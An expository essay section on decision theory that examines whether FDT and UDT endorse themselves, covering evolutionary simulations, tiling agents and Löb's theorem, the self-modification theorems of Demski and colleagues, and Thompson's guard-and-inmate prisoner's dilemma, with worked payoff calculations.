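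FDT might spread through a population if its followers recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and defect against CDT agents. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, if a fraction x of the population follows FDT, FDT agents then earn 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x on average and CDT agents earn 1. FDT has the advantage however rare it is, as long as no defector can pass for an FDT agent.

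In chicken, the same kind of calculation gives a mixed population. Suppose FDT agents swerve both against each other and against drivers who always go straight, and let x be the FDT agents' share of the population. FDT agents then earn 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, and the fixed drivers earn 5x. These payoffs are equal at x = 1/3. The fixed drivers do better and spread when x is above 1/3, and FDT agents do when it is below, so the population settles at one-third FDT agents. Everyone then earns 5/3 on average, although a population made up entirely of FDT agents would earn 3.

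Whether FDT endorses itself depends on how the procedures rank by FDT's own standard, and neither Topper's simulation nor these sums test that directly. A simulation measures what an agent's descendants or imitators earn under the rules of the environment. The games in Topper's paper also don't give the agents different roles, so they leave out the asymmetry that is supposed to cause trouble for FDT.

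The LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) shared the study in *Found Paper*, and a commenter objected that its evolutionary contest left out EDT. The discussion turned to a transparent box that holds either $1 or $100. If a predictor expects an agent to take $1 on seeing it, she puts in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If she expects the agent to leave it, she reverses these probabilities. An EDT agent takes whichever amount it sees, and earns 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99 on average. An FDT agent leaves the $1 but takes the $100, and earns $99 on average.

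The commenter replied that an EDT agent who knew about the game beforehand could bind itself to leave the $1, so an EDT agent can become an FDT agent whenever doing so benefits it. On this view, an FDT agent has made a universal commitment it can't undo, and whether that commitment is worthwhile depends on all the environments the agent might meet. Another participant found it odd to call EDT better if the best an EDT agent can do is turn itself into an FDT agent.

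## Proofs that an agent would keep its own decision rule

Since 2013, a few researchers have tried to prove that certain agents would keep their decision rule even if they could replace it. They call the subject tiling because an agent that builds a successor like itself, which then does the same, starts a pattern that repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

### Successors that must prove their actions safe

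The earliest work concerned agents that reason by proof and don't use expected utility. Yudkowsky did this research with Marcello Herreshoff and announced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agent acts only if it has proved, in some logical system T, that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or has no important effect. The agent could build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

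The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will think of things that its builder didn't. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will do only what T proves safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove line 2. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So the agent can trust T about a statement in advance only if it can already prove that statement.

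To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Logicians can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

- If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves L, then φ". T can check its own proofs, so it proves "T proves L" as well. From these two it proves φ.
- T can go through that reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". Combined with its trust in its proofs of φ, this gives "if T proves L, then φ".
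- But that is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can check that it has, and φ follows.

Since φ could be "0 = 1", a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove anything.

A formal system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. That successor's own successor would need a still weaker one, and the chain would eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without falling below a fixed strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, calls their constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". In one, the agents can end up believing that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first doesn't have to approve all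 its judgements in advance.

Work on the logical version has continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, run into the same obstacle, and proposes two logics that avoid it. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor has a program prove that a safety proof will exist later, which is easier than proving safety directly. He expects the method to be brittle.

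### Why probabilities avoid the obstacle

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof above requires T to check its own proofs with complete certainty, but a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities has to leave a small margin. If it gives φ a probability of 95%, it may be almost sure that it gives φ at least 94.9%, but not that it gives φ at least 95%. The margin can be as small as we like, but it can't be zero, so the proof fails.

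A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilities. A sensible system can disprove "0 = 1", so it can prove that it gives that statement a probability of at most 1%. It can therefore prove "if this system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 95%, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would then have to prove that 0 = 1. Ordinary logical systems avoid this because, as Gödel showed, a consistent one can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

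Avoiding the obstacle doesn't show that an agent will trust its successor, and Armstrong didn't show this either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show it for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Two theorems for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if she would not prefer to modify him, even if she could. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts her later selves in this sense. In their model, a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to some other observation. Each such action is paired with one that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to rewire itself. A policy's effective behaviour is what the agent does once all its modifications have taken effect.

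The first theorem is about UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Its one assumption is Policy Fairness, the condition that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Suppose a UDT1.1 agent considers installing a device that will force her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. She could also choose the policy of pretending to install it and then taking one box anyway. The effective behaviour is the same, so by Policy Fairness the two policies have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy has an equivalent that doesn't involve self-modification, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

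Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every response, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They would like a proof that works even if the agent can't predict what its later self will do.

They therefore turn to UDT1, which chooses each response separately. Their second theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, she must judge each of that policy's actions at least as good as the action she actually takes. Suppose she strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, a policy with the same effective behaviour and no modifications is equally good. By Policy Coordination, that policy's action for her present observation is at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts her strict preference.

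In an example from the paper, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases her memory of the choice, tells her this is the second time, and asks again. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. We can add a third option to the first press, pressing green and also fixing the second press as green.

Suppose a UDT1 agent thinks there is a 20% chance that she will press green the second time. Pressing green now is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, and the third option, modifying herself, is worth $10, so she would modify herself. Policy Coordination fails because pressing green both times is as good as her actual policy, yet she values pressing green now at only $2.

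### Trust without knowing the later choice

Policy Coordination comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, so the second theorem doesn't explain why she should trust them. The third theorem, also for UDT1, replaces both earlier assumptions with five others:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, and that response doesn't modify anything further.
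- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its outward twin would be if the agent were going to make the fixed response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever second response belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair she could name.
- Action Coordination: she is certain that the second response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
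- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: she is certain that she will choose whichever response looks best on its own.

The proof starts with the value of the self-modifying action and shows, step by step, that some ordinary action is worth at least as much. With the two buttons, it goes as follows for an agent who is sure she will press green the second time and for one who gives it a 20% chance:

| What the agent evaluates | Assumption used to reach this line | Sure of green | 20% chance of green |
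|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing green and fixing the second press as green | | $10 | $10 |
| Pressing green, if the second press will be green anyway | Limited Self-Modification, Fine-Grained Fairness | $10 | $10 |
| The best pair of presses | None, since no pair beats the best one | $10 | $10 |
| The best first press, if the second is whichever belongs to the best pair | Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 | $10 |
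| The best first press, if the second is whichever looks best on its own | Action Coordination | $10 | $4 |
| The best first press, with nothing further assumed | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $10 | $4 |

The value drops at Action Coordination for the doubtful agent. She knows from the payoffs that green is part of the best pair, but she doubts that green will look best when she considers the second press alone. The confident agent has no such doubt and gains nothing by fixing her second press.

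In this game she has to know which button she will press, but the theorem doesn't require that in general. If a blue button paid as much as green on the second press, she could be sure of getting $10 without knowing which of the two she would press. She would still have to know the value of her later choice, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues regard this requirement as a weakness, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

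An appendix proves a variant with a simpler but stronger coordination assumption, which is that learning one response never changes which other response is best. Even the confident agent violates this assumption, because learning that her first press was red would make red the better second press.

### Copies and opponents

The different observations can belong to different people instead of one person at different times. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's future self is another part of the environment if the agent is part of the world she reasons about. Two copies who know their own numbers can therefore take the place of the first and second press.

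But the theorems use a single utility function and a single set of prior beliefs for every observation. They cover copies who want the same outcome, or an agent who averages over the roles before learning hers. Suppose each of two copies can give up $1 to give the other $5. Before the agent learns her role, a policy of giving in both roles is worth $4 to her. A copy who has learned her role and counts only her own money would rather keep her dollar and fix the other copy's response as "give", which gets her $5. The two copies are then maximising different quantities, so the proofs don't apply to them.

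For copies with a common goal, UDT1.1 needs only Policy Fairness. UDT1 also needs Action Coordination, which can fail. One version of Dai's game pays $12 for "A for 1, B for 2" and $10 for the reverse. If both copies expect the reverse, the letter each has in the reverse looks best to it. Copy 1 would pay up to $2 to pick A and fix copy 2's choice as B. Before the copying, the agent might want to fix both letters, but Limited Self-Modification allows her to fix only one, so the third theorem doesn't cover that case.

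None of the theorems is about FDT. The first carries over to policy-level FDT, because its proof assumes only that the agent gives equal value to policies with the same effective behaviour. The formula published in 2017 sets one response and holds the others constant, so an FDT agent who expects to press red the second time would also pay to fix her second press. That looks like a failure of self-endorsement in a fair problem with only one player. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the two presses don't differ in any relevant way, so she should imagine both changing together. This reply doesn't help in the $12 game, where the copies must pick different letters.

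Policy Fairness allows opponents to respond to the agent's behaviour, including what she would do in a situation that never arises, as Newcomb's predictor and the blackmailer do. It fails when an opponent distinguishes between agents who would behave identically. In the game of chicken, for example, suppose the opponent reads the agent's code and swerves only if she has installed a patch that forces her to go straight. With the patch she gets 5. If she goes straight without it, they crash and she gets 0, so she prefers to modify herself.

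An opponent may do this without meaning to reward any particular procedure. Suppose two programs each cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, and they do. The same theorem that prevented an agent from trusting its successor makes cooperation possible here. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

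Such an opponent can search for proofs only up to a limit, so he may fail to prove that an agent with complicated code will cooperate, even if she would. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she then gets 0, while an agent with simpler code and the same behaviour gets 2. She has a reason to simplify her code, and Policy Fairness fails. Demski and colleagues consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how she thinks, so they would exclude this game, although any opponent with limited computing power might play this way.

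### Agents who have not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches. One difficulty is that UDT relies on an agent's early beliefs, which may be almost arbitrary if she has limited computing power. They want such an agent to use what she later works out whenever doing so is advantageous.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The agent first sees some practice tosses of a biased coin. The predictor then tosses the coin, asks her for $10 if it lands heads, and pays her $100 on tails if she would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing the practice tosses she actually saw, UDT1.1 recommends using them to estimate the bias, and paying only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she estimates that chance at 95%, paying has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50,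 so she refuses. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, UDT1.1 recommends paying whatever she saw. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from further thought.

A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption that the agent knows the value of her later choice. If her estimate falls short by at most ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. The paper then proves that, under certain conditions, the average error of an agent who learns over many rounds tends to zero. An agent who misjudges by $10 in each of the first ten rounds and never again has an average error of 10 cents after 1,000 rounds. If somebody copies an agent only once, for a single game, she has no later rounds in which to make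 up for her mistakes.

The main version of this result also assumes that what the agent does on one observation is no evidence about what she does on another. The paper shows why this assumption is needed with an example of two actions. The first is worth 0.9 if her response to the other observation is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while the second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if choosing the first means that the other response is bad, and choosing the second means that it is good, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, so the assumption rules out the correlation that makes FDT agents cooperate.

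The paper offers two alternatives to independence. The first requires the agent's actual choice to be best whatever she does on the other observation. This is false for the red and green buttons, where green is best only if the other press is green too. The second requires her to keep exploring her options, which again takes many rounds.

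## The guard and inmate dilemma

The theorems of Demski and colleagues apply only when every copy is maximising the same quantity. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* is about copies who begin to maximise different quantities once they learn their roles. Its author, Jack Thompson, has been writing a series of posts that try to address FDT's flaws and critics, and in one of them, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, he calls himself "an FDT apologist". He first made the argument on his Substack newsletter for less technical readers, when he still assumed that FDT and UDT computed the same recommendations in different ways. By the time he posted the LessWrong version in 2025, he had concluded that they disagree even in some very simple games.

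In Thompson's game, somebody clones a deterministic agent (one who always does the same thing given the same information) and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. One copy, chosen at random, is the guard, and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role, and they can't communicate.

| What they do | Inmate gets | Guard gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
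| Only the guard defects | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Only the inmate defects | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both cooperate, each gets 4 more than if both defect. The averages, which Thompson doesn't list, are the expected payoffs for an agent who is equally likely to get either role.

### Why the copies defect

Thompson argues as follows:

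1. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT made a different recommendation to agents with exactly her beliefs, graph and observations.
2. The guard and the inmate have observed different things, so FDT's recommendation to the guard and its recommendation to the inmate are separate variables. Neither depends on the other.
3. The guard therefore holds the inmate's act fixed, and defects. The inmate reasons in the same way and also defects.
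4. Two copies with the policy "always cooperate in this game, whatever your role" would both do better.
5. An agent who knew that the game was coming would therefore not want to act like an FDT agent.

He concludes that FDT either doesn't endorse the winning strategy or doesn't endorse itself. He quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's own complaint about CDT, that a theory that advises agents to change their decision method as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

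If Thompson is right, FDT's supporters have also overstated what it achieves. When MIRI published Soares's exchange with his anonymous correspondent, it claimed in the introduction that FDT recommends cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two agents who know they are following FDT. The guard and the inmate fit that description.

One objection is that Thompson's graph leaves out a link between the two recommendations. He answers that neither recommendation can depend on the other, because a function can consistently give guards one recommendation and inmates another. Both could depend on some third computation, C. But FDT sets the guard's recommendation directly, which cuts the arrow leading into it from C. Changing the guard's recommendation therefore doesn't affect C, and so doesn't affect the inmate's.

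An agent who conditions on her choice, as in EDT, leaves that arrow in place. Suppose the guard thinks the inmate will match her act with probability m, whichever act she chooses. Cooperating is worth 4m − 4(1 − m) = 8m − 4, and defecting is worth 6(1 − m) = 6 − 6m. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%, and the inmate's threshold is the same. So a common upstream computation can lead this kind of agent to cooperate, but Thompson is right that it can't do so for an agent who applies the 2017 formula to his graph.

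### Counting one role or both

Step 3 moves from "the guard holds the inmate's act fixed" to "the guard defects". Thompson doesn't calculate expected utilities for this step, and whether the step holds depends on whose payoffs the guard counts.

Let p be the chance that the inmate cooperates. If the guard counts only her own payoff, cooperating is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4 and defecting is worth 6p. Defecting is better by 4 − 2p, which is at least 2. Now let p be the chance that the guard cooperates. For the inmate, cooperating is worth 8p − 5 and defecting is worth 6p − 1, so defecting is again better by 4 − 2p. Both defect and get −0.5 on average, 4 less than if both had cooperated.

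Now suppose the guard evaluates her choice as she would have before learning her role, when she was equally likely to be either player. She still holds the inmate's act fixed:

- cooperating as guard: 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 3p + 0.5
- defecting as guard: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

Cooperating is better for the guard by 2p + 1, which is at least 1. The same holds for the inmate, so both cooperate and get 3.5 on average, even though neither imagines that her choice affects the other's.

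Cooperating lowers the guard's payoff by 4 − 2p and raises the inmate's by 6 + 2p. She defects if she counts only her own loss, but cooperates if she gives each change a weight of one half because she might have been either player.

Thompson recognised that the 2017 paper is unclear about whether an FDT agent should update on her observations. FDT's formula doesn't condition on the observation, but the paper's general equation for expected utility includes it as an input for all three theories. Thompson thinks updating would make FDT's problems much worse, so he assumes for the sake of argument that FDT doesn't update and tries to show that the problem remains. With his payoffs, however, it seems to go away. An FDT agent who doesn't update on her role cooperates, and she has no reason to want another rule, because no policy in the game averages more than 3.5.

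The argument does work if FDT agents update on their roles. In the opening summary, Thompson in fact distinguishes FDT from UDT on the ground that only FDT updates. On this reading, an FDT agent who foresees the game would give up as much as 4 to replace FDT with a rule of cooperating in both roles. But Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly accept this reading, because it would also undo their answer to the transparent-box Newcomb problem. There the agent leaves the $1,000 only because she still counts the case in which she would have seen an empty box.

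Thompson could still defend step 3 without having the guard update, by saying that learning her role changes what she wants. She would then value only what happens to the guard, even in situations where she would have been the inmate, and would defect under either evaluation. The 2017 formula doesn't rule this out, since it takes the utility of each outcome as given. But an agent who foresees such a change in her preferences has a reason to bind herself whichever decision theory she follows.

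The roles don't have to be equally likely for the copies to cooperate. As long as the chance of becoming the guard is between 20% and 80%, mutual cooperation has the highest average payoff, and FDT agents who don't update on their roles achieve it. At 90%, mutual cooperation averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, but having only the guard defect averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.9. An agent with a 90% chance of becoming the guard would therefore want the guard to defect and the inmate to cooperate, even before learning her role.

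### The footnote about policies

The LessWrong user Menotim replied to Thompson by quoting the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that ranges over policies. Menotim thought that simple versions of both FDT and UDT have the problem, and that the same change fixes both.

Thompson largely accepted this. He suggested adding a node to the graph for the agent's whole policy, upstream of all her individual decisions. The agent would set this node to each possible combination of decisions and calculate its value without updating on her role. He said this seemed to work but he would think about it more, and he was a little disappointed that the paper's formula didn't already do it. He also added a note at the top of his essay that its conclusion applies to the published formula and not necessarily to the preferred version.

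Choosing between policies instead of actions is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose each player compares whole policies but counts only the payoff for her own role. The four policies correspond to the four rows of the payoff table. The guard ranks "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate" highest, at 6, and the inmate ranks "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate" highest, at 5. Each carries out her part of the policy she prefers, so both defect.

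The guard defects whether or not each copy imagines setting the other's policy too. If she thinks the inmate will adopt the same policy as her, she chooses the one that exploits the inmate. If she thinks the inmate's policy is independent of hers, defecting is still better by 4 − 2p. She cooperates only if she also evaluates policies as she would have before learning her role. Thompson's version includes this requirement in the phrase "updateless expected value", but the footnote mentions only policies.

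Thompson compares his problem to the one Dai found in 2010, in which copies of a UDT agent had to pick different letters. But even before Dai's repair, UDT judged each action as it looked before the agent observed anything. A guard who uses that version and sees no correlation between the copies' choices compares 3p + 0.5 with p − 0.5, so she cooperates. The unrepaired version of UDT therefore already handles Thompson's game.

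In Dai's game, the copies have the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter whether they evaluate their options before or after learning their numbers. They need to coordinate, and they can do so by choosing whole policies. The guard and the inmate have different payoffs, so it matters when they evaluate their options. Once each counts the payoffs of both roles, cooperating is better whatever the other does, so they don't need to coordinate.

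### A version that needs both repairs

Thompson's claim that the problem survives without updating becomes true if the payoffs change slightly. Suppose cooperating alone gives the inmate −8 instead of −5, and the guard −7 instead of −4. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma for each player. If only one copy defects, the average payoff is now −1, which is worse than the −0.5 if both defect.

Suppose the guard evaluates her choice before learning her role and holds the inmate's act fixed. If p is the probability that the inmate cooperates, cooperating is worth 3.5p − (1 − p) = 4.5p − 1, and defecting is worth −p − 0.5(1 − p) = −0.5p − 0.5. Cooperating is better only if p is above 10%. If each copy expects the other to defect, both defect and their expectations are correct. An agent who compares whole policies before learning her role chooses mutual cooperation, which is worth 3.5.

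When one player's payoffs are the other's plus a constant, copies who choose one action at a time before learning their roles can get stuck in mutual defection if T + S is less than 2P. Here T is one player's payoff for defecting alone, S is the same player's payoff for cooperating alone, and P is that player's payoff for mutual defection. In Thompson's game, the inmate's T + S is 5 − 5 = 0 and 2P is −2, so the copies can't get stuck. In the harsher version, T + S is 5 − 8 = −3, so they can.

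| Average payoff to each copy | One action at a time, after learning roles | Whole policies, after learning roles | One action at a time, before learning roles | Whole policies, before learning roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's game | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Harsher version | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 or 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dai's game | $0 or $10 | $10 | $0 or $10 | $10 |

These figures assume that each copy treats the other's choice as fixed when she considers a single action. The figures for whole policies in Dai's game also assume that the copies break ties the same way.

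The harsher version therefore supports a weaker form of Thompson's conclusion. An agent who follows the published formula and expects mutual defection would rather give both copies a rule to cooperate. If she expects cooperation, she has no reason to switch.

### Ignoring which side one is on

Thompson's copies would also cooperate if each ignored her role. Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* includes a graph of a symmetric game, where a single node for the theory determines both players' acts. Copies who ignored their roles would have the same input, so that graph would describe their game too. The only possible outcomes would be mutual cooperation, worth 3.5 on average, and mutual defection, worth −0.5.

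But ignoring a role could mean two things. One is that the copies leave their roles out of the calculation, and so must always act alike. This works in Thompson's game but fails in Dai's, where copies who ignored their numbers would pick the same letter and get nothing unless they tossed coins.

Or they could ignore their roles only when deciding whose payoffs to count, and still let the roles determine what each does. If they also choose whole policies, Dai's copies get their $10, and the guard and the inmate cooperate in both versions of their game. This is the same as evaluating policies before knowing the role, so ignoring the role works in general only if it amounts to the updateless repair that Thompson accepted. An agent who thinks a guard should count only the guard's payoff will find neither repair convincing.

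### Swapping the labels

The 2026 LessWrong comment about twins in a red room and a blue room proposes a way for the copies to cooperate without giving up what they have learned. The commenter swaps the colours in the complete record of the computation behind FDT's recommendation. The agent can't write this record out, because it would have to contain itself, but she can reason about it. The swap works whether she assumes that FDT recommends cooperating or defecting. This leaves her a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so she cooperates.

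This looks harder to apply to the guard and the inmate, because their payoffs differ as well as their labels. But the guard's payoffs are just the inmate's plus 1:

| What the player does | What the other does | As inmate | As guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −5 | −4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 6 |
| Defects | Defects | −1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to every payoff adds 1 to every expected utility, so it never changes which act ranks higher. If we swap the labels in a record of FDT's computation for the inmate and add 1 to each value, every comparison is still correct, so the result is a valid record for the guard. If FDT decides only by comparing expected utilities, and breaks ties the same way for both roles, it must recommend the same act to both.

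Thompson answered the missing-link objection by arguing that a function can consistently prescribe one action for guards and another for inmates. This is true of functions in general, but FDT is one particular function, and nothing in its formula would make it prescribe different actions for the two roles in this game. A guard who realises this can compare a payoff of 4 if both cooperate with 0 if both defect, while the inmate compares 3 with −1. Both then cooperate, although each counts only their own payoff.

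Whether an FDT agent may reason like this depends on what she imagines when she supposes that FDT recommends something else. The proof shows that FDT's two recommendations are in fact the same, but not that if one were different, the other would be too. In a later note, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Thompson lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might work as usual except for that one pair of numbers, or the plus sign might stand for a different operation. He likewise asks whether FDT, if it had recommended something else, would have differed in only that one case or in its whole procedure.

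The guard has to decide which change in FDT to imagine. If she imagines FDT's recommendation changing only for guards, the inmate still defects, and she should too. If she imagines a change in how FDT weighs the expected utilities, the inmate's act changes with hers. In Thompson's graph, only one case changes, but swapping the labels requires a change in the procedure.

Thompson also suggests a way to avoid imagining impossible things. If FDT recommends cooperating, then anything follows from the supposition that it recommends defecting, including 0 = 1. An agent who could identify the suppositions that lead to contradictions could discard them and be left with what FDT recommends. Thompson calls the idea speculative and thinks it probably won't work, partly because nobody has written FDT down as a formal system. Even if it did work, it would not settle the guard's case, because which supposition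 leads to a contradiction depends on what FDT recommends. Someone would first have to specify exactly which function FDT is, including what the guard should suppose about the inmate.

FDT's supporters have described shared functions in ways that fit either view. Soares and Levinstein treat agents as instances of a decision algorithm combined with beliefs and utilities. Once the guard and the inmate know their roles, their beliefs differ, so they share an algorithm but not the whole combination. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper says that two agents must act alike if they apply the same algorithm to the same problem. He adds that FDT can take account of decision functions that are only similar, but he gives no rule for deciding whether two roles pose the same problem.

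Yudkowsky and Soares's own practice supports swapping the labels. They expect an agent who goes to the gym today to go next week too, because the two decisions don't differ in any relevant way. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, so the guard's extra 1 can't be a relevant difference. By that standard, Thompson should have given the two copies a single node, and his game would then be no harder for FDT than the ordinary twin prisoner's dilemma.

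The argument from symmetry is much older than FDT. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), Anatol Rapoport gave perhaps the earliest version. He argued that because the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, rational players will choose the same action, and therefore the one that is better for each of them when both choose it. The game theorist Ken Binmore replied that such arguments allow only outcomes in which both players act alike, and so turn two separate decisions into one collective decision.

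Binmore's reply is strong against Rapoport, who was writing about any two rational players. It is weaker when the players are copies who know the same things, since they can't act differently. The guard and the inmate are an intermediate case, because they could conceivably act differently, and only the argument about FDT's procedure shows that they won't. The 2015 paper extends its own form of the symmetry argument to some asymmetric games by sorting the players into groups whose members are all alike. If sorted by role, the guard and the inmate would each be alone in a group, so this extension gives neither of them a reason to cooperate.

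Swapping labels no longer works if the payoffs differ by more than a constant or a change of scale. Suppose the guard gets 20 instead of 6 for defecting alone. Both players are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but a comparison that is valid for the inmate may no longer be valid for the guard. The agent also wouldn't want her copies to act alike, because before she knows her role, mutual cooperation is still worth 3.5, but having only the guard defect is worth (20 − 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5.

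An FDT agent who doesn't update on her role finds this better policy without comparing whole policies. Whatever the guard does, she does better on average by cooperating as inmate. Given that the inmate will cooperate, she does better on average by defecting as guard. If she instead assumed that the copies must match, she would get 4 less on average.

### A gift from the guard

In the guard and inmate game, both copies prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection even after they learn their roles. A simpler game lacks that common interest. The guard can give up 1 so that the inmate gains 10, and the inmate makes no choice. As before, which copy becomes the guard is random.

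Before the agent knows her role, a policy of giving is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 to her, and a policy of keeping the money is worth 0. Once she knows she is the guard, giving is worth −1 if she counts only her own payoff. If 1,000 pairs of copies play and every guard gives, the inmates gain 10,000 in total and the guards lose 1,000. The average gain across the 2,000 players is 4.5, but each guard loses 1 and gets nothing back.

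This game has only one decision, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action, and Menotim's footnote makes no difference. Swapping the labels doesn't help either, because the inmate makes no choice and the guard therefore can't expect a matching act in return. An EDT agent who knows that she is the guard also keeps her money, because giving wouldn't be evidence of anything good for her.

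FDT's recommendation again depends on whether the agent updates on her role. If she does, she keeps the money as guard, though before the copying she would have paid up to 4.5 for a device that made her give. If she follows the formula as printed, she supposes that FDT recommends that guards give, finds that this is worth 4.5 on average, and gives.

The gift resembles the payment in counterfactual mugging, where the agent also pays after an event that could have gone the other way, because a policy of paying looked good beforehand. But the inmate actually receives the 10, whereas nobody receives the $10,000 in counterfactual mugging if the coin lands tails. Someone who finds it absurd to pay for the sake of a possibility that didn't happen might still want the guard to give, out of concern for the inmate.

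With even odds, counting both roles equally leads to the same choices as caring equally about both copies. A CDT agent who cared equally about them would give up 1 so that the inmate gets 10, which raises the total by 9. She would also cooperate in Thompson's game, where cooperating gives the other copy 6 + 2p and reduces her own payoff by 4 − 2p, so the total rises by 2 + 4p. If she cared equally about both copies all along, she would have no reason to bind herself before the copying. These games threaten self-endorsement only for an agent who will care about one copy and doesn't yet know which.

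They also depend on her believing beforehand that she could get either role. Suppose the original always becomes the guard and the clone the inmate, and the agent is sure she will still be the original after the cloning. A policy of giving is then worth −1 to her from the start, so an FDT agent who keeps the money has no reason to change. Someone who thought she had an even chance of waking up as the clone would want the guard to give. The 2017 formula takes each agent's beliefs as given, so it can't be used to decide which of them is right. Thompson avoids the difficulty by assigning the roles at random.

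### Whether these games are fair

Thompson's game seems to meet both of Yudkowsky and Soares's informal conditions for a fair problem. The guard and the inmate know the rules, and their payoffs depend only on what the two copies do. The organiser never asks which theory they follow or how they reached their decisions.

Each copy's payoff in Thompson's game depends partly on the other copy's act, as it does in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for FDT. Both games match every player against a copy of herself, so neither singles out FDT agents as the game with Fiona's two buttons does. CDT agents also get −0.5 on average in Thompson's game, and agents who cooperate in both roles get 3.5.

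A defender of FDT could more plausibly object to the gift. Whether the inmate gets 10 or nothing depends on a choice she doesn't make, and an agent who expects that she could be either player is in effect rewarded for what she would do in the other role. That looks like the donor who rewards people for being two-boxers in a problem they haven't faced. But the guard's choice is part of the same game, and the agent might have had to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares also need this distinction. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who finds the second box empty is poorer because of what the predictor thinks she would have done if it had been full. If they called the gift unfair because it rewards her for a choice she doesn't get to make, they would have to call that problem unfair too.

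## Whether failing to recommend itself counts against a theory

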